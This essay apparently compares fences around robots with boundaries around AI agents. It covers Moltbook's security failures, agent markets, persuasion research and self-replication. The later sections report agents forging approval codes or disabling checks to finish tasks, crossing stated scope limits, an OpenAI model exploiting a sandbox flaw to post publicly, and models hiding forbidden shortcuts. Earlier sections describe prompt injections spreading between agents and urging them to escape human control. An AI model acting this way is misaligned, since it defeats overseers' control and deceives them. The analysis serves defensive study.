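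At first, Moltbook had almost no barrier to outsiders. The security company Wiz examined the site within days of its opening, and *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Wiz took minutes to find a key that opened the entire database. The database held 35,000 email addresses, private messages and 1.5 million access tokens, each of which let its holder act as one of the agents. The key also allowed anyone to rewrite existing posts, which thousands of agents might then read. Schlicht had directed an AI to build the site and said he hadn't written a line of its code. Moltbook closed the holes within hours, with help from Wiz.

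The database listed about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. People could also post directly by sending the site a simple web request. According to Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

In February Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a maths puzzle in garbled text that a language model can solve faster than a person. The security company 10a Labs notes in *When Agents Talk* (2026) that people can get past it by hand or by giving the puzzle to a language model. No such test can detect an owner who tells an agent exactly what to post, because a real agent is taking the test.

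Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that acts only at its scheduled check-ins should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner may prompt it at any time. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average time between an agent's posts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those times. Gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give a $\sigma/\mu$ of about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3.

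Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as under human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the autonomous group and 54.8% in the human-influenced group. Li also traced six of the themes that had made Moltbook famous, including a lobster religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The timing method detects human prompting only indirectly. An owner can schedule dictated posts every four hours, and an agent left alone may post irregularly because it finds nothing to reply to. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown after the database leak, when Moltbook reset every token and owners had to reconnect their agents. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular agents tended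 to have attentive owners, which makes human prompting more likely but doesn't prove it.

Other evidence suggests that people were closely involved. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that activity peaked during American and European business hours, although agents can run at any hour. It also found signs of coordination, such as numbered variants of one name or identical posts, among 3,734 agents (13.7% of those in its data). One operation posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 names.

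### Moltbook after the launch

*Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped by the end of a 40-day period. It counted agents as stopped after just two days of silence, so some may have come back.

Most agents evidently didn't stay on Moltbook. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, tracked activity there until 6 October 2026. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell more than tenfold. Only about 185,000 agents ever posted or commented, roughly 12% of the 1.5 million that Moltbook reported. At the end of the study, the site was still receiving about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few tens of new active agents.

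Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. A Meta executive wrote that the team had created "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. This resembles the identity binding that Chan and colleagues describe. In June the site listed 206,839 of its nearly 2.9 million registered agents, about 7%, as "human-verified". Its new terms also make owners solely responsible for what their agents do.

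Linking an agent to its owner helps establish who is responsible for a harmful post, but it doesn't show whether a person or the agent wrote it. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) points out that Moltbook doesn't record whether people drafted or edited their agents' posts.

### Attacks on the network

The study by Zhang and colleagues covers 27,269 agents over the first nine days, with 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. A pattern-matching program flagged 15,915 attacks. Of these, 61.5% were "API injection", which targets the interfaces programs use to exchange commands, and 31.9% were social engineering, which relies on persuasion. Only 3.7% were prompt injection.

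That last figure probably understates the problem, because many of the persuasive posts urged agents to free themselves from human control. A post that succeeds in this is a prompt injection, even if the program labeled it as something else.

Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts averaged 309 points and ordinary posts 51, and conclude that the site's ranking amplifies attacks. But the four highest-scoring attack posts had about 2.8 million points between them. Even if all 15,915 flagged items were posts, those four would account for more than half of all the points attack posts received. Someone may also have inflated their scores. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, nearly six times the number of agents active in Moltbook's busiest week, and one widely discussed post described a flaw that let an agent vote repeatedly.

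The replies are better evidence of how agents reacted. About 7.5% of the responses to attacks were warnings or other defensive replies, 4.9% went along with the attack, and 17% discussed it as an interesting philosophical question. Agents that agreed to something in a reply may not have done it, and people may have written some of the replies.

10a Labs examined 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and classed 18.28% as harmful. Most were merely manipulative, a category the researchers admit may be too broad. They classed 3,378 posts (1.48%) as malicious and grouped the malicious content into 74 types of behaviour. These included attempts to collect passwords and keys, route agents' traffic through outside servers, and get agents to run commands on their owners' computers or install untrusted add-ons.

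An agent that reads 15 new posts every half-hour reads 720 a day. At a share of 1.48%, about 11 of those would be malicious if such posts were evenly spread. It would be hard to avoid them by skipping certain forums, because 10a Labs found harmful posts among ordinary discussions of trading and automation. Exposure could be far higher at times, since two spam campaigns reached about 5,000 posts in a single minute.

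According to 10a Labs, it makes little difference whether a person or an agent wrote a malicious post, since the agents that read it face the same instructions. This weakens the argument that people in an agent channel are harmless because its rules apply to them too. The rules may limit how often people post, but a single post can reach many agents.

### How prompt injection spreads

On a network like Moltbook, agents take other agents' output as input. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) explains that a single injection can therefore pass through many agents. Suppose a post tells agents to copy it. An agent that wrongly obeys publishes the text under its own name. Other agents read that copy and some of them publish it again, so the text can keep spreading without the attacker doing anything after the first post.

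Whether the text spreads or dies out depends on a simple product:

$$R = n \times q$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents that read each copy and $q$ is the share of them that republish it. If 200 agents read each copy and 1% republish it, $R$ is 2 and the number of new copies doubles every round. With a round every half-hour, the tenth round alone would produce 1,024 copies, five hours after the first post. If only 0.4% republish it, $R$ is 0.8 and the text gradually disappears. (The figures are invented, and the model ignores agents that see the same text twice.)

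A network's operator can therefore contain an outbreak even if some agents remain gullible, by limiting how many agents see each post or removing copies before many have read them. Shutting the channel brings $n$ to zero, at least on that site. Moltbook's 44-hour shutdown had a different purpose, but it showed how easily an operator can close an agent-only network without closing anything people depend on.

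Researchers have shown that such chains can work. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated a self-copying prompt that spread between OpenClaw agents.

The security company Zenity Labs ran a less harmful experiment on Moltbook itself. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that its posts led more than 1,000 agents in over 70 countries to visit an outside website in less than a week. Other agents published variations of the posts without further effort from the researchers.

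Zenity Labs counted agents by internet address, which is approximate because several agents can share one address and one agent can use several. Opening a harmless link is also a much smaller mistake than sending out a password, and in the company's laboratory tests, agents largely ignored simple prompt injections. But the visits show that text from a stranger could make many agents act outside Moltbook.

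Attacks of this kind don't need many attackers. Tran cites an assessment that counted 506 prompt injections in Moltbook's first 72 hours, most of them from one malicious actor. Moderators could have stopped much of this by blocking that one operator, except that at the time anyone could easily register again.

### Access to the owner's files

Keeping people off a network brings $p$ in the exposure model close to zero only if the agents on it are also cut off from people elsewhere. Many of the agents on Moltbook were personal assistants that could also read their owners' email, manage their calendars or run commands on their computers. Each of those agents was a crossing point between the network and a person. The designer of a robot cell knows where its few gates are, but Moltbook gained a new crossing point each time somebody connected an assistant.

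Shapira and colleagues explain that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all of the computer's files, stored passwords and services. If such an agent reads a post that tells it to send a tax return to a stranger, and it obeys, the post has harmed someone who may never have looked at Moltbook. Tran points out that an attacker who controls an agent may gain every permission its owner has given it. Because the agent already runs on the owner's computer, the attacker doesn't have to break into it.

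Ordinary conversation can leak information too. In some of the private messages that Wiz found, agents had shared working keys for other services in plain text. Zhang and colleagues found 572 pieces of public text that matched the pattern of such keys, though some may have been fakes or examples.

Closing the network doesn't necessarily end the danger. OpenClaw agents keep notes in memory files and can edit their own operating instructions. If an injection gets into one of these files, the agent may read it again after moderators have deleted the original post. Attackers can also get in through add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills. Tran reports that researchers found malware in hundreds of them, including some that collected passwords saved in the browser.

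Shapira and colleagues tested OpenClaw agents for two weeks on private servers, where twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. Some agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Other attacks failed, including an attempt to broadcast a prompt injection to the agents. The paper describes eleven selected failures, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

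The agents in this test ran in sandboxes and could use only the services their owners had chosen. If an owner let an agent read a calendar but not change it, someone who took over the agent could see the owner's appointments but couldn't cancel them.

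## Separate markets for AI agents

An AI agent that can spend money can lose it, and when agents trade with one another, one agent's mistake can also move prices and hurt people who never dealt with it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest containing this harm in a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade among themselves. The sandbox encloses the whole market, whereas an ordinary sandbox confines a single agent.

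### Four kinds of agent market

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, classify agent markets by origin and permeability. People may plan a market, or it may arise spontaneously as they start using agents. Permeability is how much the market and the human economy can affect each other, and a sealed market has none.

The simulated town in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) has a planned market sealed off from the real economy, so a crash among its 100 agents would harm only simulated people. The market in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was also planned, but it was permeable because agents traded employees' real belongings.

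A spontaneous and permeable market forms without anyone designing it. People give shopping agents their card details, shops use agents to sell, and the agents start negotiating with each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect this outcome unless someone intervenes, and point out that it amounts to agents joining the existing economy.

Sealed markets that arise spontaneously are the hardest kind to find. The nearest example is an experiment in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), in which agents that needed energy to keep running began exchanging resources without being instructed to trade. The example only partly fits because researchers had planned the test environment. Outside a laboratory, some separation might arise by accident if people and agents found it impractical to do business with each other.

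### Who controls the boundary

Tomašev and colleagues write that a fully sealed market "would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. This is true of a market meant to do business, but a sealed market can still be useful for research, since researchers can use what they learn elsewhere, even if money can't leave the market. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest testing agents for high-risk sectors in sealed environments first.

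According to Tomašev and colleagues, permeability is a collective property that no single actor controls. A factory owner, by contrast, can decide alone how high to build the fence around a robot arm. Suppose 1,000 firms trade in an agent market and agree to keep its currency separate from ordinary money. If one firm starts buying that currency with dollars, the other 999 are also linked to the dollar economy, because they can trade with that firm. Each firm has a reason to break the agreement, since customers want agents that can deliver real goods.

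The effect of a collapse also depends on how much trade goes through agent markets. If they handled a thousandth of all trade, they could collapse without most people noticing, but if they handled half, a collapse would affect nearly everyone, whatever the rules at the boundary.

Some harm would reach people outside the market even if every agent worked correctly. An agent that does bookkeeping inside the market can displace a bookkeeper outside it, and Tomašev and colleagues call this displacement perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable market. The exposure model excludes both this harm and the warehouse pickers' strained shoulders, because neither involves a machine failure.

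### One purchase from start to finish

Much of the proposed boundary comes from a follow-up paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). It argues that very general abilities might first appear in a network of specialized agents that hire one another, so testing the agents one at a time could miss the danger. It proposes keeping the network in a market connected to the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure only at a few monitored points.

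Suppose a bakery owner wants an agent to buy flour for no more than £400. The owner first has to register the agent. The market links the agent's identifier to the bakery's verified legal identity, and any agents that this one creates carry the same link.

The owner then pays £400 into a supervised exchange and receives 400 credits, a currency that only agents use. The agent has to look up flour prices through a vetted gateway instead of browsing the web. The gateway supplies data from approved sources and can filter out hidden instructions. The agent negotiates with three mills' agents and agrees to pay one of them 380 credits. The market records the deal in a log designed to reveal tampering, and could hold the credits until the mill has met the terms.

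Circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or stop trading, apply to the whole market in the meantime. If flour deals suddenly multiplied, the breakers might first raise fees or limit how often the busiest agents can trade. In an emergency, they would pause all non-essential activity.

So far, everything has happened inside the market. A person must approve the order before a lorry leaves the mill. The mill then changes its 380 credits into pounds at the exchange. If the flour never arrives, the bakery knows which company to sue.

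If an attacker tricks the agent into giving away everything it has, the bakery loses £400 rather than its savings. That protection depends on restricting the exchange of money for credits, because an agent that could buy more credits at any time would have no real limit. Converting credits back into money also needs restrictions. If every agent's owner could sell credits at once, a panic in the agent market could reach ordinary bank accounts within seconds.

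### The 2010 flash crash

The New York Stock Exchange has had circuit breakers since 1988, the year after the Black Monday crash. Tomašev and colleagues want them in agent markets largely because of the US flash crash of 6 May 2010. The flash crash began at 2:32 p.m. and lasted about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, mostly within a few minutes, and then recovered much of the loss.

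US regulators traced the crash to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that fed orders to the market at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume works badly when volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. In an invented example, if 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If other programs then trade contracts back and forth with each other until volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, even though no new buyer has appeared. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of individual trades to show that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not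 change their trading pattern as prices fell. As in some of the mining accidents, the trouble came from interactions between parts that were each working.

The flash crash soon spread from futures to shares. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that by 2:45:28, standing orders to buy Spy, a fund that follows the same index as the futures, had fallen to about a quarter of their morning level.

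At that moment CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, automatically paused them for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The E-mini's price began to recover, followed by Spy's. The original seller's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then and kept going until 2:51, so it apparently sold more than half of its order while prices were rising. The pause therefore seems to have helped without removing the seller, by giving buyers time to come back. (One crash can't show what would have happened without it.)

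A five-second pause in an agent market would help automatic checks far more than human supervisors. Five seconds is long enough for a program to make hundreds of trades, but too short for a person to investigate anything.

A halt in one market also doesn't protect the markets connected to it. Individual shares separately ran short of buyers from about 2:45, and the SEC, the US securities regulator, later worked with exchanges on pausing any single stock whose price moved too far. An agent market's circuit breakers would likewise have to cover the exchange of credits for ordinary money. If they stopped only the trade in flour, owners could still rush to sell their credits.

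### The leakage problem

*Distributional AGI Safety* identifies a basic conflict in this design, which it calls the leakage problem. An agent market has economic value because it can affect the real world, but every channel that lets it do so can also carry harm. The gateway that supplies the price of flour to the bakery's agent could pass on a false price or a hidden instruction, and the channel for placing orders could carry a fraudulent order.

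The risk grows with the number of channels. If each of $n$ channels has a chance $r$ of letting something seriously harmful through in a year, and the channels fail independently, the chance of at least one such failure is:

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If each channel independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10% with ten channels and about 63% with a hundred. Closing channels lowers the risk, but each closure also removes something people used the market for.

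Human approval of outside actions is supposed to catch what the other safeguards miss. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might manipulate the approvers or overwhelm them with requests. Even a normal volume of requests could overwhelm them. A person who spends two minutes on each request can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, so a market with 100,000 outside actions a day would need more than 400 approvers. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would take about four people, but a person or a program would first have to identify those requests correctly. Approvers can also miss a dangerous request, as most of the testers did in Anthropic's coding task.

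*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that AI overseers watch the market first. They would pass suspicious cases to automated adjudicators, which could freeze an account or a transaction. Only the hardest cases would reach human experts.

AI supervision is weaker if the supervisor resembles the agent it supervises. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an AI agent with real money. The agent kept giving customers discounts, so Anthropic appointed a second agent as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, and tripled the number of refunds. The two agents used the same model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many blind spots.

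In one case, an employee proposed that the shop agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both AI agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The shopkeeper agent could not make payments without a human check, which limited the damage it could do, but that check would not necessarily have caught an illegal promise.

Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge problems inside the market. Agents may learn to keep their activity just below the level that triggers a circuit breaker, so the paper recommends keeping some triggers secret and changing them. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, which could drive careful agents out of business unless buyers pay extra for certified ones. If a company or a group of agents took control of the central systems that run the registry and the circuit breakers, it could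 turn the safeguards off or use them against competitors.

Their recommendations also conflict with each other. They want open standards that let any agent trade with any other across platforms, because closed platforms would hold back competition. But making the market easy for any agent to join also makes it easier for problems to spread beyond it.

### Spending limits and divided powers

Later designs rely less on a wall around the market and more on rules for the agents inside it. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, would set each agent's spending limit by how well it withstands three kinds of test. They measure whether the agent keeps to its constraints when its instructions are compressed, whether it rejects invented facts, and how it behaves when someone puts pressure on it in an ethical dilemma. The agent's tier is:

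$$k = \min(g_1, g_2, g_3)$$

Each $g$ is the tier the agent's score on one test would earn. An agent that reaches tier 4 on two tests and tier 1 on the third gets tier 1, because being good at spotting false claims doesn't make up for ignoring a budget. Scores also decay until the agent takes the tests again. At a decay rate of 0.1 a month, a score of 0.8 counts as 0.44 after six months.

Baxi proves that an agent's exposure can't exceed the budget for its tier. "Exposure" here means the penalties in the agent's current contracts, which the rules already cap, so the proof doesn't cover losses to outsiders like those in the flash crash. A limit on each agent also does little about shared mistakes. Ten thousand agents with a limit of £100 each could lose £1 million between them if they all fell for the same trick.

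*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes dividing authority so that no single agent sets the rules for a task, does the work and judges the result. This might have helped in the office shop if the judge had used a different model from the shopkeeper. The paper is a blockchain foundation's proposal for its own network and token, and its main case study describes a design for settling cross-border payments but does not report a trial of it.

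### Experiments with agent marketplaces

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a sealed market to see how well agents trade. The researchers, from Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. The benefit to the customer was:

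$$U = V \times F - P$$

$V$ is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice its average price, and $P$ is the price paid. $F$ is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. If a meal's average price is $20, a customer who pays $18 gets a benefit of $22 when the order is right and a loss of $18 when the requested flautas are missing.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

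All the models chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, and in most cases they hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor in one of their tests. Restaurants in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by improving their food.

The researchers also had some businesses cheat by using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a weakness that many agents share is more dangerous in a market than scattered errors of the same size, because the shared errors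 all favor the same businesses.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a market with real goods for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then haggled on the company's Slack for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods. One agent bought a snowboard identical to the one its employee already owned.

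Alongside the real market, Anthropic ran three copies whose deals didn't count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Sellers with Opus got $3.64 more on average for the same item, a large difference given the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. But people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

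Tomašev and colleagues also suggest using a separate currency to give every user the same number of credits, so that their agents can bid on equal terms for shared resources such as computing time. They recognize that stronger agents may still bid better, and the Anthropic experiment suggests that users with weaker agents might not notice the disadvantage.

Neither experiment tested whether a boundary would hold under pressure. Only data could leave the simulated market, and Anthropic's traders were volunteers and colleagues with small budgets. Anthropic notes that its market wasn't especially competitive or adversarial, and that it would not recommend leaving out human approval in the real world.

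### Legal zones and regulatory sandboxes

Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing agent markets in regulatory sandboxes, for example to manage a university campus's energy grid or a city's driverless delivery vehicles. "Sandbox" has a different meaning here. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which classifies types of sandbox, describes a regulatory sandbox as a supervised legal or administrative setting for limited testing, in which regulators and companies learn from each other. Its boundary determines which rules and supervision apply, and need not keep anyone away from the machine.

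Japan's special zones for robots show the difference. In 2003 the government approved a zone in Fukuoka prefecture that made it easier to get permission to test robots on public roads. Tsukuba, a city north-east of Tokyo, later obtained a zone where people could ride upright electric vehicles such as Segways on the pavement. Both zones brought machines closer to the public, which raised $p$ in the exposure model, so safety had to come from supervision, low speeds and the small number of machines.

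The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes for AI, in which a company develops or tests a system under a plan agreed with the authorities. The sandboxes can include supervised tests in real-world conditions. A company that follows the plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, but remains liable for damage to other people. People who are hurt can therefore claim compensation, but this liability does not keep them physically separate from the system.

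The Act does require isolation in one situation. A company that reuses personal data in a sandbox for certain public-interest projects must keep the data in a separate, protected environment. An agent market on a university campus could likewise have both kinds of boundary, with a permit that limits the trial to one campus and a separate currency that limits how much money its agents can lose. With the permit alone, a faulty agent could still switch off the heating in an occupied building.

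## Where the comparison between machines and software fails

A fence protects people from a welding robot partly because the robot's arm reaches only a few metres, stops within about half a second, and follows the same program whether or not the fence has a gap in it. AI agents have few of these properties, so a boundary that is more than enough for the robot may not contain an agent.

### Six conditions

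Six conditions help to make physical segregation work:

1. The hazard has limited reach.
2. It moves slowly enough for people or safety devices to stop it.
3. The machine does not seek a way out.
4. The boundary can tell people and machines apart.
5. Crossing points are few.
6. One party controls the boundary.

Segregation can survive without all six, as it does on railways, but each missing condition puts more weight on the others.

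In the table, "yes" means designers can normally rely on the condition, "partly" means they can rely on it only in some situations, and "no" means they can't rely on it.

| Case | Limited reach | Slow enough to stop | Seeks no way out | People and machines told apart | Few crossings | One party in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced robot cell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless metro | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
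| Automated mine | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Painted lane for self-driving cars | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Coding agent in a sandbox | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Agent-only network | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Agent market | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |

Several of these judgements are debatable. A metro is rated only "partly" for stopping because its trains can't stop for someone who steps onto the track just ahead. A mine has few entrances, but water carts and repair crews use them all day, and a truck can fail to detect a person on foot. A painted line doesn't confine a swerving car, and each driver decides whether to obey it.

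A sandbox limits what a coding agent can affect only until someone accepts its code, which then runs on real servers. A reviewer can reject a bad repair but cannot recall data the agent has already uploaded through an approved address. Moltbook's operator could close the site but could not control what the agents could reach on their owners' computers. No one controls an agent market's separation from the ordinary economy, because any firm can open a link between them, and each link adds to the leakage.

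### Persuasion across a boundary

The designer of a robot cell can work out how far the arm could throw a part, but there is no similar limit on how far the effects of text can reach. An agent in a sandbox may have no access to a network or anyone's files, but its user still reads its answer, because the agent's purpose is to provide one. If the answer is a false safety report and a manager acts on it, the harm happens outside the sandbox without any breach.

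Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) measured how persuasive such text can be in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. Compared with the control conversations, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points and the AI models moved them about 13. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21p, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p.

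When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That drop is reassuring about opinions, but less so when someone approves a payment ten minutes after reading an agent's advice.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (r = 0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Human readers are therefore a weak filter for a sandboxed system's output.

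An AI that can change people's opinions cannot necessarily get them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this by asking participants to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Across two studies with 14,779 British adults, conversations with an AI averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid to take part in the conversation, so the result is weaker evidence about whether an AI could talk an employee into handing over a password.

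Earlier results were more modest. In an experiment with 5,198 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with a video of a human advocate, chosen for its strong effect in previous work. On a five-point scale, the chatbot shifted views on immigration policy by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most of this research covers public policy and uses American and British participants. The same numbers may not apply in other settings, such as a purchasing department in Jakarta.

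Allowing only written reports, with no live conversation, would help a little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations were 41% more persuasive than a single AI-written message with one model and 52% with another, so the single message still had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

Warnings about AI persuasion have a mixed record. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations that argue people out of conspiracy theories. Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. (A boundary that blocked all persuasive text would have blocked this benefit too.) But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection to the participants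 who saw it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the case of a faulty agent. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser argued for the wrong answer in every one of the early conversations. They learned to distrust it only when something other than the adviser showed them they had been wrong. If they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser later persuaded them 21% of the time. If they didn't, it persuaded them 48% of the time, about as often as an adviser that had always been right.

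### Copying

A robot arm that breaks through its fence is still one arm. If a password or a customer list leaks from a sandbox, anyone who receives it can copy it with almost no effort, and recovering one copy doesn't remove the others. A flaw in one sandbox also exists in every installation of the same version. Software is easier to repair, though, because a supplier can patch a million sandboxes overnight, while someone has to visit each fence to fix it.

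An AI model is a file, so an escaped agent might copy itself. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. They had tested the models on 86 tasks, such as obtaining computing resources and copying a model's files out of a protected system.

By October 2026, the threat looked closer. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. In their tests for Anthropic, a small model got an AI running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Some larger models completed the whole process in simplified tests.

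Such copies would spread slowly, taking days to double in number, but no one could switch them all off from a central point. If the number doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. Removing 90% of them would set the spread back by only ten days. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to make devices harder to infect but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

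### The boundary as an obstacle

People may look for ways around the boundary of a robot cell, but a welding robot never does, even when a closed gate keeps it from finishing a car body. An AI agent may look for a way around a restriction that keeps it from finishing its task.

In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models three tasks that nobody could complete within the documented rules. In one, the agent had to release a new version of a program, but the release required an approval code that the responsible manager had not issued. The agent could stop and report the problem, but it could finish only by forging the code or disabling the check, much as a worker might tape down an interlock. The models broke the rules in 29.2% of runs. When the researchers added instructions to keep going until the job was done, the rate rose to 58.3%.

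*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in security testing, where a client hires someone to attack some systems and leave others alone. The goal of each of the 30 tasks was just beyond a stated limit, and the eight models crossed that limit in 13% to 66% of runs. These rates are upper bounds for ordinary work, where there is usually a permitted way to reach the goal.

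Agents also take forbidden shortcuts in tests that weren't designed to be impossible. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked attempted such shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models did not reliably admit these attempts afterwards, so asking an agent whether it stayed inside the boundary is a poor substitute for checking a log that it can't edit.

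Lee and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions. Its user told it to post results only to an internal Slack channel, but the task documentation called for a submission to a public GitHub page. The model followed the documentation. When its sandbox blocked access to GitHub, it found a vulnerability in the sandbox and made the public submission. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities for unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to one such model after seeing new kinds of failure, and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

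A boundary can fail with far fewer holes when an agent searches for them. Suppose there are 1,000 possible routes out and one is open by mistake. A machine that a fault sends down a random route gets out one time in a thousand, but an agent that tries each route in turn always gets out. The exposure $p$ in the exposure model then depends on how capable and determined the machine is, so the designer can no longer calculate it from the boundary alone.

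More capable agents don't have to be worse at respecting limits. In *ScopeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when there were no limits, and when there were, the share of its runs that respected them was 35.6 points higher. This is good news about training, but training makes the machine itself safer, whereas a fence was attractive because it worked even if the machine behaved badly.

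### Delay in place of distance

Distance protects people from a robot arm because it takes time to cross. Software has no distance to cross, but its operators can add the time directly by holding each action before it takes effect. If an agent goes wrong, the number of harmful actions that get out is

$$N = r \times \max(0,\ t - h)$$

where $r$ is the number of actions per second, $t$ is the time needed to detect the fault and halt the agent, and $h$ is how long the system holds each action.

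Suppose an agent starts making wrong payments at 50 a second, and detecting the problem and stopping the agent takes 25 seconds. With no hold, 1,250 payments go out. If the bank holds every payment for slightly more than 25 seconds, the first wrong one is still waiting when the agent stops, and the bank can cancel all 1,250. A 20-second hold would let 250 through.

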